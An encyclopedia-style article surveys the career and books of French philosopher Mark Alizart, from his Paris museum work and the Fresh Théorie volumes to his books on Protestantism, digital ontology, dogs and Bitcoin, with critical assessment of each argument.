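# Mark Alizart: French philosopher, curator and author on computation

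## Philosophy and the Paris art institutions before 2015

Mark Alizart is a French philosopher and essayist who worked at the Centre Pompidou, the Palais de Tokyo and the Ministry of Culture. He writes short, speculative books on religion, computing, dogs, cryptocurrency and climate politics. Before he published any of these, he co-edited *Fresh Théorie*, a series of essay collections from the 2000s, and helped introduce French readers to Stuart Hall (1932–2014). Hall was a Jamaican-born theorist who helped found British cultural studies, the study of how culture and media carry power and how audiences reinterpret them.

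His main books are these:

| French title | Publisher | Year | English edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuart Hall* (with Hall, Éric Macé and Éric Maigret) | Éditions Amsterdam | 2007 | – |
| *Pop théologie* | Presses universitaires de France (PUF) | 2015 | – |
| *Informatique céleste* | PUF | 2017 | – |
| *Chiens* | PUF | 2018? | *Dogs*, 2019? |
| *Cryptocommunisme* | PUF | 2019? | *Cryptocommunism*, 2020? |
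| *Le coup d'État climatique* | PUF | 2020? | *The Climate Coup*, 2021? |

A question mark means the publisher and years in that row still need checking against a publisher's or library's record. The bookseller Abbey's does list *Dogs* under its English title. The dates of the 2015 and 2017 books come from a short biography, the Fondation Vincent van Gogh Arles' *Mark Alizart*. Fondation Pernod Ricard's *Mark Alizart Pop Théologie* (2015), the notice of a launch talk on 5 March 2015, supports the 2015 date.

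### Training and posts

It is unclear where Alizart studied philosophy, or to what level. The Arles foundation and the American literary magazine *The Believer* both call him a philosopher, but neither names a university, degree or teacher. In *Fresh Theory* (2006), the critic Jens Emil Sennewald instead described him as a 31-year-old journalist, which would put his birth around 1974 or 1975. The label "philosopher" fits the books he later wrote, but it is not evidence that he held an academic post.

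The firmest date is for his time at the Centre Pompidou, a large Paris arts complex that houses the national museum of modern art, a public library, cinemas and a music research institute. In Zérodeux's interview *Mark Alizart*, he recalled working there on discussions and lectures in 2005. He did not give his job title or the years he started and left.

The Ministère de la Culture describes the Palais de Tokyo, also in Paris, as a contemporary art centre that shows new work and promotes the French scene. An undated note in The Believer calls Alizart the centre's associate director. The note mentions an exhibition catalogue of 2008 but not *Pop théologie*, so it probably dates from between 2008 and early 2015. Alizart had an earlier connection to the centre through Marc-Olivier Wahler, its new director in 2006, who wrote for the first *Fresh Théorie* volume.

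The Ministry of Culture runs the state's visual arts policy, which a speech by one of its ministers describes as supporting creation, spreading artists' work across the country and giving the profession a structure. Alizart's post there is the least well documented. The Fondation Vincent van Gogh Arles lists the Palais de Tokyo, the Centre Pompidou and the ministry as his former employers, but it gives no titles or dates, and the order may not be chronological.

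### Fresh Théorie

"French Theory" is the American name for a body of French thought from the 1970s, above all the work of Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari, Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. Scholars at American universities built new disciplines on it, including gender studies and postcolonial studies, and by the early 2000s it was returning to France in that altered form. Alizart and the art critic Christophe Kihm, editor of the magazine *Artpress*, asked what use could still be made of concepts that were thirty years old and had thrived in another country. Their 565-page collection, *Fresh théorie*, addressed this question with texts by 35 authors, grouped under the headings "Communities", "Identities", "Forms" and "Mutations". Alizart and Kihm also ran Monday evening talks at the Espace Paul Ricard, a privately sponsored venue in Paris.

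Alizart's opening essay was partly an attack on his elders. According to Sennewald, he held that the master thinkers of the 1970s contributed to a state of mind that prepared the ground for neoliberalism and its emphasis on fluidity and flexibility. He also complained of sect-like university circles ruled by patriarchs. The newer writers worked in the more open field of art and followed what Sennewald calls the credo of pop, that the way past the culture industry is through it.

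Alizart compared his generation to the electronic duo Daft Punk, who had called themselves the first generation that did not have to choose between disco and punk. He wrote that the contributors to his volume were the first who did not feel they had to choose between a return to the "grand narratives" (all-embracing accounts of history, such as Marxism) and a return to taking them apart. The art historian Tristan Trémeau, reviewing the volume in l'art même (2008), could not tell which of the two returns disco was supposed to represent. He also thought that Alizart had confused French Theory, the American product, with the French philosophy behind it, which is a serious mistake in a book about what happened to ideas as they travelled.

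Trémeau thought only three essays stood out: Laurent Jeanpierre's on the politics of displacement, Olivier Schefer's on how philosophers and film-makers make catastrophe sacred, and Catherine Malabou's on how to get beyond endless postmodern repetition. He judged most of the rest to be fairly generic studies of things like DVDs and GPS. Sennewald was friendlier and enjoyed the philosophy of ringtones and biker gangs, but still wanted a more systematic and condensed treatment. Both critics worry that a lively choice of subject can stand in for an argument, a concern that could fairly be raised about Alizart's later books on dogs and Bitcoin.

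Two more volumes followed. Alizart and Kihm's *Fresh théorie II* was a gothic "Black album" of zombies and vampires that also covered cryptology and pornography. Their *Fresh théorie III* took up "manifestations", a French word for both street protests and apparitions, and covered May 1968 and the attacks of 11 September alongside poltergeists, flash mobs and the television series *Lost*. According to the late 2008 issue of *l'art même*, the first volume had appeared three years earlier, which implies 2005, and both sequels were already out. The third marked the fortieth anniversary of May 1968, so it dates from 2008 or shortly before.

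### Five hours with Stuart Hall

Looking back on the series in his interview with Zérodeux, Alizart said he had tried to bring into France the idea that attention to practices helps to shift theory, an idea he credited to Hall. They met because of "Africa Remix", an exhibition at the Centre Pompidou in 2005. Hall was an authority on postcolonial studies, so Alizart thought him an obvious choice for the programme of talks. Alizart took a television crew from the Centre to a visual arts institute in London, where Hall, by then old and ill, talked for more than five hours.

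The interview became the core of *Stuart Hall* (2007), a 141-page book by Alizart, Hall and colleagues. Éric Maigret and Éric Macé, both specialists in media and culture, wrote a preface to explain Hall to French readers. Éditions Amsterdam published the book in its Méthéoriques series.

Zérodeux presents the book as the first in French on Hall's thought. This is plausible, since a 2022 survey of French editions in La Vie des idées lists it first, ahead of a collection of Hall's essays that the same publisher brought out in 2008. Alizart's memory of the period is less reliable. He recalled that no work of this kind was accessible in French and that the American philosopher Judith Butler had only one book in translation, but the journal *Réseaux* had printed Hall's most famous essay in French in 1994, and at least two of Butler's books were out in French by 2004, one of them from Éditions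 Amsterdam itself. Alizart and his co-authors gave Hall a prominent place in a wave of translation that had already begun.

Hall first presented his famous essay "Encoding/Decoding" in 1973. The common model of communication at the time had a sender, a message and a receiver, and any difference between what the sender meant and what the receiver understood counted as a fault in transmission. Hall divided the process into partly independent stages. Broadcasters encode events by selecting, ordering and framing them, using professional habits and assumptions that they mostly share with the powerful. The finished programme therefore leans towards one "preferred" meaning. Viewers then decode it using their own knowledge and from their own position in society, so they may take a different meaning from it.

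One of Hall's own examples is a debate about holding down wages. A minister might say on television that everybody must accept smaller pay rises in the national interest, because large ones feed inflation. A viewer who accepts this entirely and concludes that strikers are selfish makes what Hall called the dominant reading. Another, who agrees about inflation in general but strikes at her own factory because she considers her case an exception, makes a negotiated reading. A third, who takes "national interest" to mean the employers' interest, makes an oppositional reading. All three understand the minister's words but interpret them from different social positions, which for Hall made watching television a political matter. La Vie des idées finds the same principle throughout his work: the sense people make of their experience affects how they act and which side they take.

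Alizart told Zérodeux that the essay made the whole of sociology look at how gender, race and class affect the reception of a programme. The essay was certainly very influential, but its first big test supported only part of its argument. David Morley, a colleague of Hall's in Birmingham, showed episodes of the BBC programme *Nationwide* to 29 groups of viewers and published the results in 1980. Viewers interpreted the programme actively, as Hall had proposed, but class alone did not predict how they would read it. Among groups from the same class, for example, apprentices tended towards the dominant reading and shop stewards towards the oppositional one.

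### Active audiences and the rejection of cybernetics

Alizart took from Hall above all the claim that spectators are never passive and that their activity has the power to emancipate. By the time of the interview, just before he published *Informatique céleste*, he had extended the claim to computers. He said that a person who assembles a Facebook page is "a Hallian individual", whose birth Hall predicted. In his account, people in front of a screen reshape the messages that reach them, and culture is the sum of the "bubbles" they each produce.

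This stretches Hall's theory considerably. The worker who rejects the minister's message has not changed the broadcast, and Hall never supposed that her reading carries as much weight as the broadcaster's. The dominant meaning stays dominant because institutions support it. Facebook users produce messages, but the company decides which ones other people see, so encoding continues, now under the company's control. Alizart keeps the hopeful half of the theory and says little about the half that concerns power, although he himself described Hall as a Marxist who studied mass media to understand hegemony.

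Alizart thinks French philosophers failed to take an interest in the computer, and he traces this failure to the 1950s, when cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, arrived. France rejected it thoroughly, he told Zérodeux, as "a comet's tail of mechanistic thinking", meaning the last trace of an old doctrine that living things are machines. Another reason, he said, is that the computer has become almost an extension of its user, and people do not notice a medium that close to them. He found it ironic that postmodern philosophers had long dreamed of removing the human being from the centre of the world, yet now that computing makes this possible, "we're like a horse rearing up in front of an obstacle".

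Alizart's complaint is too simple as history, and he doesn't say who rejected cybernetics. The field's founding text, Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, was published in 1948 by Hermann in Paris as well as in America. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan lectured on psychoanalysis and cybernetics in 1955, and the philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued with the cyberneticians at length in his 1958 book on technical objects. The complaint is probably truer of French academic philosophy than of French thought as a whole. But it explains why Alizart saw *Informatique céleste*, an essay on ontology and digital theology, as filling a gap.

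### Traces du sacré and the Arles symposia

Alizart's other long-running interest, religion, also has a source in his museum years. From 7 May to 11 August 2008 the Centre Pompidou held "Traces du sacré", an exhibition of some 350 works by almost 200 artists, from Caspar David Friedrich to Bill Viola, which then travelled to Munich. According to e-flux's *Traces du Sacré* (2008), the organisers started from what the sociologist Max Weber called the disenchantment of the world. They argued that secular society freed artists from the Church, but that the questions religion had answered remained, and a significant strain of modern art grew out of them. The Centre Pompidou's *Traces du sacré* (2008) describes an accompanying programme of films, concerts and lectures.

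It is uncertain how much Alizart contributed to the exhibition and its catalogue, *Traces du sacré* (2008). The Believer credits him with editing the catalogue. The University of Lausanne's entry for the catalogue essay on the painter Franz Marc, Stavrinaki's *Marc, Pferd in Landschaft* (2008), names the editors as Jean de Loisy, Angela Lampe and "Marc Alizard", which must be a misspelling of his name. The University of Navarra's library lists the catalogue under Pacquement, Loisy and Lampe, without Alizart. But that entry also gives Loisy's dates as 1901–1992, though he curated the exhibition in 2008, so the omission should not count for much. Alizart was very likely one of three editors. There is no ground for calling the exhibition his, because e-flux names Loisy as curator and Lampe as joint curator and does not list Alizart among the organisers.

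Alizart continued to combine art history and theory after he turned to writing books. The Fondation Vincent van Gogh Arles lists two symposia under his name, without stating whether he organised them or spoke at them, and dates the proceedings of both to 2018. The first, "Van Gogh – Duchamp: oil and water?", on 30 and 31 January 2015, paired the painter with Marcel Duchamp, who had exhibited ordinary manufactured objects as art. It took place five weeks before the launch of *Pop théologie*, Alizart's book on the Protestant sources of postmodernity. The second, "Van Gogh Pre-Pop", took place on 17 and 18 March 2017, the year *Informatique céleste* came out.

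## The books on religion and computing, 2015 to 2017

### Pop théologie

*Pop théologie* belongs to Perspectives Critiques, a PUF series directed by the Belgian legal philosopher Laurent de Sutter, who joined Alizart for the launch talk at the Fondation Pernod Ricard. In the book, subtitled *protestantisme et postmodernité*, Alizart traces postmodern culture, with its distrust of authority and fixed meanings, to Protestant sources.

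The Lausanne theologian Olivier Bauer (2018), in *Is Protestantism More or Less than Modern?*, traces Alizart's argument through the modern period, which Alizart dates from 1750 to 1870. Revolutionaries overthrew authority and law but were anxious about living without them. Alizart calls modernity a "yearning for Protestantism" because Protestants already knew how to live without them. In Alizart's blunt version of Martin Luther's teaching, obeying the Law was itself the sin, and believers should trust in God's goodness and give themselves to family, church and profession. John Calvin brought back a moral law but kept it minimal (love God and your neighbour), which freed energy for preaching and for public service in teaching, the army and administration.

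The Law keeps coming back, however, and each time people escape it through another reformation. John Wesley's Methodists offered a salvation that people could physically feel, at a time when mechanisation was impoverishing them in body and spirit. They also restored the value of the self, which Lutherans and Calvinists had judged hateful. Cultivating one's inner life became a vocation, and outside the churches the same sensibility became Romanticism. Hegel then made salvation depend on thinking better, which meant accepting the world as it is and recognising its laws as the laws of one's own thought. In America, Ralph Waldo Emerson preached faith in oneself. When statistics and evolutionary theory seemed to leave no room for free will, the remaining option was to believe in freedom anyway, as the best way to bring it about. The American philosopher William James did this in his diary in 1870,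 which may be why Alizart's period ends in that year.

The thesis may be too easy to extend. The pattern would carry on into the late twentieth century, when artists and philosophers again announced that authority and meaning had gone, but if every revolt against law counts as Protestant, no revolt could count against the thesis. Catholic countries are a better test, and it does poorly there. France, where Methodism never had more than a small following, had a revolution and a Romantic movement with few Protestants. The thesis works better for Hegel, who trained at a Protestant seminary, and for Emerson, a former minister.

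Olivier Bauer accepts Alizart's account and concludes that Protestantism helped create modernity, but he relies on Alizart alone for this. He also describes Protestantism as "a posture rather than religion". That is a fair reading of the book, but it weakens the historical claim, because two groups can share a posture without one having learned it from the other.

### Informatique céleste: from information to self-knowledge

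Hegel is one of several figures in *Pop théologie*, but in *Informatique céleste* Alizart builds a whole theory of the universe on Hegel's *Science of Logic*. The fullest discussion of *Informatique céleste* is a three-part review that Sébastien Bauer published in 2017 in *Quadern de les Idees*, a Catalan magazine he directed. Bauer (not the Lausanne theologian of the same name) teaches philosophy and the anthropology of management at Toulouse Business School. The second part of the review, *El teu proper guia espiritual serà una intel·ligència artificial*, opens with a summary of the first and quotes the book at length in Catalan.

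Alizart starts from the idea that God is a computer, which he considers almost as old as computing. He finds it in Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem*, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among the technology-minded hippies of the 1970s and in cyberpunk. (He calls *God and Golem* the founding essay of cybernetics, but it came out in 1964, sixteen years after Wiener's *Cybernetics*.) He says people usually dismiss the idea as naive because nobody has given it a philosophy. He wants to supply one, a "digital ontology" that treats reality as fundamentally information.

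For this Alizart needs a wide sense of *informatique*, the ordinary French word for computing, in which electronic machines are only one case. He defines computing as the knowledge that the substance of the world is one. When humans gain this knowledge and fill their world with machines that process information, they come to share with them "a consciousness that is the consciousness of matter itself".

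The next step in the argument is that the universe consists of information. Sébastien Bauer explains this with atoms, whose parts physicists describe using probabilities. Nobody can predict one throw of a die, but the total of millions of throws is very predictable. Similarly, trillions of tiny uncertainties add up to a table that seems solid and permanent. On this view, philosophers should give up the notion of substance, something that stays the same underneath all change.

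This does not establish a digital ontology. Quantum theory gives the probabilities of what an experimenter will measure, and the claim that things consist of probabilities, or of information, goes further. The physicist John Wheeler made that claim in 1989 with the slogan "it from bit", but as a conjecture. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, objected in 2009 that "digital" and "analogue" describe ways of modelling reality, not reality itself. Sébastien Bauer comes close to conceding this when he says that computer scientists get so far with ones and zeros because they accept that binary code is only a language and that the world is not really like that. His explanation is a good reason to use digital models, but it counts against the view that the world itself is digital.

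Alizart uses Hegel to explain how information becomes everything else. Hegel's *Logic* begins with pure being, which has no features and so cannot be told apart from nothing. The movement between the two is becoming, and each later concept is also incomplete and leads to a richer one. Alizart reads this as a description of how information organises itself, first into particles, atoms and molecules, then into plants and animals, and finally into an animal that is conscious of itself and of its place in the whole. He credits Hegel with anticipating quantum physics, relativity and thermodynamics.

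Hegel would have rejected much of this. He arranged nature in stages but denied that one stage physically produces the next, and he dismissed the evolutionary theories of his day. In the *Logic* he treats calculation as so mechanical that machines can do it. Alizart can use Hegel's logic for a purpose Hegel would have disliked, but then he can't also present Hegel as having foreseen the result.

The last step concerns Spirit, Hegel's name for the mind that comes to know itself through nature and human history. Alizart thinks this is now happening through computers, in which matter, as silicon and cables, is calculating the size of the universe and the properties of its particles. He calls it an extraordinary privilege to be alive to see this. He says religions promised to reconcile words with things, the living with the dead and humans with non-humans, but could only command people from outside,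 whereas computing keeps the promise. He thinks St Paul was on the way to this truth when he told Christians to live "in the Spirit", which for Alizart means living so that the universe's knowledge of itself grows.

The weakest step in Alizart's argument is his claim that if the universe is only information, "then it has a destiny". He says this destiny is to become conscious of itself, because self-consciousness is the most stable form in which thought and being can coincide. But a universe of information could just as well produce only stars and gas. To support his claim, Alizart has to assume that information tends towards self-knowledge, which is what he set out to prove.

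### Why there is no transhumanism

Alizart doesn't think humans are about to turn into something else, even if machines are part of how the universe wakes up. "Syntheses occur," he says, "but there is no transhumanism." His example, quoted in the third part of Quadern de les Idees' review *La filosofia ha mort?* (2017), is a child with an immune disease. Doctors take the child's cells, alter their genetic code with the help of an algorithm and inject them back. The child becomes "a synthetic man" but is still a child, because human beings have always been a synthesis of nature and technique. They first combined themselves with stones, which became tools, then with pure information, which became language.

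He draws on the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who saw a tool as knowledge deposited in an object. Sébastien Bauer adds the example of the Levallois technique, in which a Neanderthal toolmaker shaped a stone core so that a flake of the intended form would come off it, and so had to have the idea of the point before making it.

The broad claim that hands, teeth and brains evolved among people who already used tools is sound, but Sébastien Bauer goes too far when he says that the genus *Homo* appeared when it began to use tools. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, roughly half a million years older than the earliest known *Homo* fossil.

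More importantly, the argument doesn't settle what people disagree about. Transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the body, can agree that humans have always been hybrids, and many say so. Alizart shows that a gene therapy does not make a child less human, but this doesn't help parents decide which alterations would be good for the child.

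### Does computing reverse entropy?

Alizart thinks Hegel's end of history coincides with the arrival of the information society, and that the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama misread Hegel when he identified it with liberal democracy after the fall of the Berlin Wall. At the end of history, as Alizart understands it, "science" takes over from philosophy. This science is the making of computers, so "the philosopher must become a computer scientist" and build the machines through which the universe can think. He expects time to go on, but people will no longer suffer it as disorder and entropy. They will have willed and created it, like the ticking of a computer's clock, and it "reverses entropy".

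This is a claim about physics, so it can be checked. The American engineer Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a source of messages in 1948 as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. The result is the average uncertainty, in bits, that a message removes. With a fair coin, each side has a probability of 0.5 and contributes 0.5 bits, so a toss gives 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads contributes about 0.14 bits and tails about 0.33, which makes about 0.47. An observer who already expects heads learns less from the average toss. A coin that always lands heads gives 0 bits.

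In Shannon's sense, a perfectly ordered source carries no information and the most disordered source carries the most. This is a problem for the book as Sébastien Bauer presents it, because he praises Hegel for seeing that information is the same as order, but also says, following Shannon, that information is equivalent to entropy, which is disorder. These claims can be reconciled only by separating the uncertainty before a message arrives from the knowledge gained afterwards.

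Entropy in physics has the same mathematical form, applied to the possible microscopic arrangements of a system. If a program sets a billion random bits in a computer's memory to zero, the entropy of the memory falls from a billion bits to none, so computing has produced order. But in 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much as the entropy of the memory fell. Physicists in Lyon confirmed the limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead in a laser trap. Ordinary computers give off far more heat than this minimum.

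Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid this increase in entropy by never erasing anything, but even such a machine would not remove any entropy. So computing reverses entropy the way a refrigerator does, lowering it inside the box while raising it in the room. The clock also needs power, usually to keep a quartz crystal vibrating.

Sébastien Bauer's examples don't support Alizart's claim. In Quadern de les Idees he predicts that humans will soon control nuclear fusion and make small suns, and he mentions a prototype machine that makes proteins from carbon dioxide. But fusion produces a great deal of entropy, and the protein machine needs an outside source of energy. This leaves a more modest claim, that people with computers can plan and direct more of the change around them.

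### Theologian or philosopher?

Sébastien Bauer called the book brilliantly written, based on a solid reading of Hegel, and likely to become a standard work on technological change. But he concluded that Alizart had written "the Bible of the computer scientists" and was, like Hegel, Marx and Fukuyama, more a theologian than a philosopher. In Bauer's view, all four believe that history follows a set plan, and each corrects his predecessor about how and when history will end, much as millenarian sects revise their dates for the end of the world. He argued that a philosopher in the line of Socrates, Voltaire and Nietzsche would doubt the whole story.

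Alizart could accept the label, since he offered the book as digital theology. He could also draw on *Pop théologie* to argue that if modern people learned from Protestants how to live without authority, then the critical philosophy that Sébastien Bauer sets against theology has a religious past too, and that a religious past doesn't make an idea false. This is a fair answer to the complaint about where the story comes from, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the plan. Alizart would still have to say what could happen in the next century that would show he was wrong about the universe's destiny, because a prophecy that fits every outcome does little to help someone understand computers.

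### Organisms and programs

The book also depends on a comparison between computing and life. Benoît Labourdette (2025), in *Is nature a computer system?*, summarises it through the history of calculating machines. Blaise Pascal's calculator of 1642 could only add and subtract. Charles Babbage's later design read punched cards and could feed its results back into itself, so it had what Labourdette calls an "emptiness" at the centre that could be filled repeatedly. (He attributes the cards to the Difference Engine, but they belong to the Analytical Engine.) He then presents DNA as source code that directs how a living being is built in every detail. On this view, machines imitate principles already at work in nature.

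The theoretical biologist Maël Montévil (2021), in *Understanding Living Beings by Analogy with Computers*, makes a strong case against molecular biology's treatment of organisms as computers. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger introduced the comparison cautiously, with his idea of a hereditary "code-script". It spread widely after the discovery of DNA, though rarely with a precise technical meaning. Biologists speak of a genetic program, but in practice they alter one small piece at a time and observe the effect on the animal. Nobody has reassembled the pieces into a program that explains the whole body.

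Montévil's alternative starts from constraints, his term for relatively stable structures that channel a process. DNA constrains the making of proteins, and some of those proteins help to maintain the DNA. An organism lasts because its constraints maintain one another. A computer's program and input, by contrast, come from outside, and the theory of computation takes them as given. Constraints also change over time in ways no one could have listed beforehand. Jointed jaws, for instance, made teeth possible and, much later, speech.

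How much Montévil's objections damage Alizart's argument depends on what Alizart means by computing. If he means the running of a program, as in the DNA example, they apply in full. If he means any process in which information takes on form, they mostly don't apply, but then almost anything would count as computing, and calling nature *informatique* adds little. Alizart's debt to Hegel brings him closer to Montévil in one respect, since both describe life as a history and not as the execution of fixed instructions, although Alizart thinks this history moves toward an end, while Montévil gives a large role to accidents.

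### Later readers

Labourdette, who founded a festival of films made with mobile phones, is the clearest example of a French writer using the book in the recent debate on AI. He had already quoted it in *Nature of reality in the digital age* (Labourdette, 2023), where he took up Alizart's ideas that virtual reality is the proper world of Spirit and that source code is becoming law. In 2025 he concluded from it that if machines belong to nature, people should learn to relate to them as they do to animals and plants. He distinguished this from the transhumanist hope of merging with machines to become immortal.

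In *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, Labourdette (2026) sorts French and some foreign writers on generative AI into several groups. He puts Alizart among the "continuists", who think that digital technology extends processes already present in living things. This group also includes Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher who has analysed posthuman utopias, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The largest opposing group consists of critics such as Anne Alombert, who argues that language models weaken people's ability to think and express themselves.

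This survey mentions Alizart in one sentence, for a book published five years before chatbots became part of everyday life. Labourdette doesn't use the book to develop his own main concept, the "entanglement" of a person with an AI they consult every day. He also isn't a consistent continuist, since his 2025 article on Alizart ends by calling AI "a major anthropological rupture".

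## The books on dogs and Bitcoin, 2018 and 2019

### Dogs and the making of civilisation

*Chiens* (2018) is a lighter book than *Informatique céleste*, but Alizart again thinks nature is coming to know itself, this time with the help of dogs. He wrote it after his first dog, a beagle called Martin Luther, died at six months. In Karlis's interview *Why one philosopher believes dogs are the bridge between humanity and nature* (2019), he said he had looked for consolation in books but found only ones for children or animal handlers. Polity published the English translation, *Dogs*, in 2019.

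Alizart's main claim is that people could not have become civilised as they did without dogs. In his view, dogs connect nature and culture because they live partly in each. Martin's profile *Exploring the 'psychic connection' between man and his best friend* quotes a passage saying that humans and dogs "have one brain between us". Alizart treats domestication as a successful strategy by dogs, which became less ferocious, learned to follow a person's gaze and multiplied into the hundreds of millions. He therefore rejects La Fontaine's fable of the free wolf and the servile dog, and the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's proposal to free dogs from their masters even against their will. He thinks people look down on obedience because they have learned to rank wildness and dominance, which they consider masculine, above tameness.

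He supports this with myths and religious stories. In Greek and Egyptian mythology, dogs guide the dead, and in a Chinese legend, a dog brings people their first seeds on its coat. Saint Dominic's mother dreamed of giving birth to a dog with a torch in its mouth. The Spectator Australia's *A dog's life is infinitely superior to our own* (2019) retells the story of Henry Suso, a Dominican friar who was carving Jesus's name into his chest when he saw a puppy playing with a dirty cloth and concluded that simple joy honours God better than self-torture does.

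These stories show what people thought about dogs, but the claim about civilisation needs archaeological evidence. It at least gets the order of events right, since La gazette des grands prédateurs' *Du loup au chien (et à l'homme)* (2018) puts the first dogs well before settled life. But hunters kept dogs for thousands of years without taking up farming. In the highlands of New Guinea, people were farming about 7,000 years ago, long before the oldest dog remains found on the island, so people could start farming without dogs. Alizart also told Karlis that dogs "have been around for longer than us", but humans appeared more than 200,000 years before dogs.

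He is also too confident about what dogs feel. He told Martin that they "definitely feel guilt", because he can see it in his own dog's eyes. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this by having owners tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. She sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had eaten it. The dogs looked guilty when scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

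The French press seems to have liked the book, though the evidence is only a few lines of praise on the bookseller Abbey's page. *Le Monde* called it "a clever treatise of canine philosophy", and *L'Express* said it suited the growing concern for animals. The Musée de la Chasse et de la Nature, a hunting museum in Paris, later published an interview with Alizart on dogs and myths in its review. In English, The Spectator Australia found the book charming, but Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *Dogs by Mark Alizart*, found a "combination of eloquence and hooey". Alizart had written that dogs hardly appear in human culture, but Donoghue replied that they are everywhere in it, and the myths Alizart himself collected suggest that Donoghue is right.

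According to Martin's profile, Alizart grew up in London, failed his science exams and moved to Paris, where he attended the Lycée Henri-IV and, by his own account, failed in philosophy.

### How Bitcoin works

Alizart told Martin that "dogs are nature's communists". In *Cryptocommunisme* (2019), he looked for communism in Bitcoin. Robin Mackay's English translation, *Cryptocommunism* (2020), is 135 pages long.

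Bitcoin began in January 2009, a few months after someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design. Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital currency needs a way to stop owners from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers each keep a copy of one public ledger, the blockchain, and follow the same rules for updating it.

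To make a payment, the owner of some bitcoins writes a message that assigns them to a new address and signs it with a secret key. Other computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent those coins, then pass the message on.

Computers called miners collect these payments into blocks. Each block includes a fingerprint of the previous block, which is a number calculated from all of that block's contents. If someone alters an old payment, the fingerprint of its block changes, and every later block stops matching.

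Miners compete to add the next block. Each miner puts an arbitrary number into its block, calculates the fingerprint and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. This is closer to a lottery in which more computing power gives a miner more chances to win, although IMD's *Are we headed for a perfect financial storm?* describes it as solving complex maths problems. In late 2025 miners were making about 10²¹ guesses a second. The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that somebody wins about every ten minutes.

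Two miners sometimes find a block at nearly the same time, which leaves two versions of the ledger. The computers then follow the valid version that took the most work to produce, normally the longer one. This rule lets strangers agree on one history without anyone in charge.

To rewrite a payment, an attacker has to produce a replacement chain of blocks that overtakes the accepted one. Suppose the payment is six blocks deep. An attacker with 60% of all computing power finds about 60 of the next 100 blocks, while everyone else finds 40. The attacker gains 20 blocks per 100, so making up the six takes about 30 blocks, or five hours. An attacker with 30% finds only about 30 of the next 100 and falls further behind.

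A weaker attacker could still get lucky. If q is the attacker's share and p is everyone else's, the chance of ever making up six blocks is (q/p)⁶ as long as q is smaller than p:

| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of ever drawing level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% or more | 100%, given enough time |

So only a majority is sure to succeed, although 45% is already dangerous. Even a majority cannot spend other people's coins or create extra ones, because the other computers would reject blocks that tried to.

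New bitcoins come into existence as the miners' reward. The winner of each block received 50 at first, and the reward halves every 210,000 blocks, roughly every four years. Since April 2024 it has been 3.125. The total therefore approaches

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million

and the supply stops growing at that point. Miners also collect fees from the people making payments.

### Marx against the state

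In *Cryptocommunism*, Alizart argues that Marx wanted to get rid of the state long before Bitcoin's libertarian admirers did. These libertarians, who were most of Bitcoin's early admirers, wanted to put money out of reach of governments and took communism to mean planning by an all-powerful state. "Contrary to most beliefs, communism is not statism," Alizart told the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, in an interview that 421 republished as *Money is the information index of this system*.

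In Alizart's reading, Marx disagreed with the anarchists about how to abolish the state. Capitalists create the state to protect their property and keep out competitors, so "the market secretes the state like an oyster secretes a pearl". If revolutionaries only abolish the government, the strongest private interests will build another, so something else has to regulate the market. According to Alizart, Marx wanted popular councils to do this, while the economist Friedrich Hayek wanted a council of unelected wise men. In his account, both failed because the Soviet party became a new state and the unelected heads of central banks served an oligarchy. Alizart sees Bitcoin as the "missing piece" because people would obey shared rules that computers apply, without a ruler.

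Alizart is right about Marx's goal, since the *Communist Manifesto* looks forward to a time when public power loses its political character. But Marx's immediate programme for money was the opposite of Bitcoin, because the *Manifesto* also calls for a national bank with an exclusive monopoly, to centralise credit in the hands of the state.

Hayek is a harder case for Alizart. According to a 2018 essay in La Vie des idées, Bitcoin has strong similarities to Hayek's *Denationalization of Money* (1976), in which he proposed that private issuers compete to supply currency. Hayek was trying to break the monopoly of central banks, whereas Alizart credits libertarians with inventing central banks. Hayek did expect issuers to adjust their supply to keep prices stable, which nobody can do with Bitcoin. Still, a precedent for private money is easier to find in Hayek than in Marx.

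### Trust and information

Alizart's best argument is that libertarians misunderstand Bitcoin. They think it frees them from institutions, but a bitcoin has value only because other people accept it, and the ledger works only because they follow the same rules. Alizart concludes that Bitcoin is itself an institution, whose purpose is freedom. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid explains his comparison with the Reformation. Luther removed the priest who stood between believers and God, which led to a new law shared by believers, not anarchy. Bitcoin likewise removes the banker, and the comparison extends to the word "credit", which comes from the Latin for "believe".

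Bitcoin's 2017 split supports Alizart on this point. Users disagreed over how large blocks should be, and the losing side left to start its own currency, Bitcoin Cash. The code could not settle the dispute, because the dispute was about which rules the code should contain. Alizart uses the possibility of such splits to answer the objection that rival coins are multiplying. He says a breakaway group has to attract enough people and then show that it can survive alone, while the rest stay together because they want to keep confidence in the currency.

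That makes Bitcoin political, but not necessarily democratic. In *Economy of (mis)trust*, the philosopher Lea Kuhar disputes the common claims that Bitcoin overcomes the problem of trust and that removing hierarchies makes it democratic. Most users, for example, cannot read the software, so they trust the programmers who maintain it, and many also trust an exchange to hold their coins. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers could not withdraw their money, even though the blockchain was working normally.

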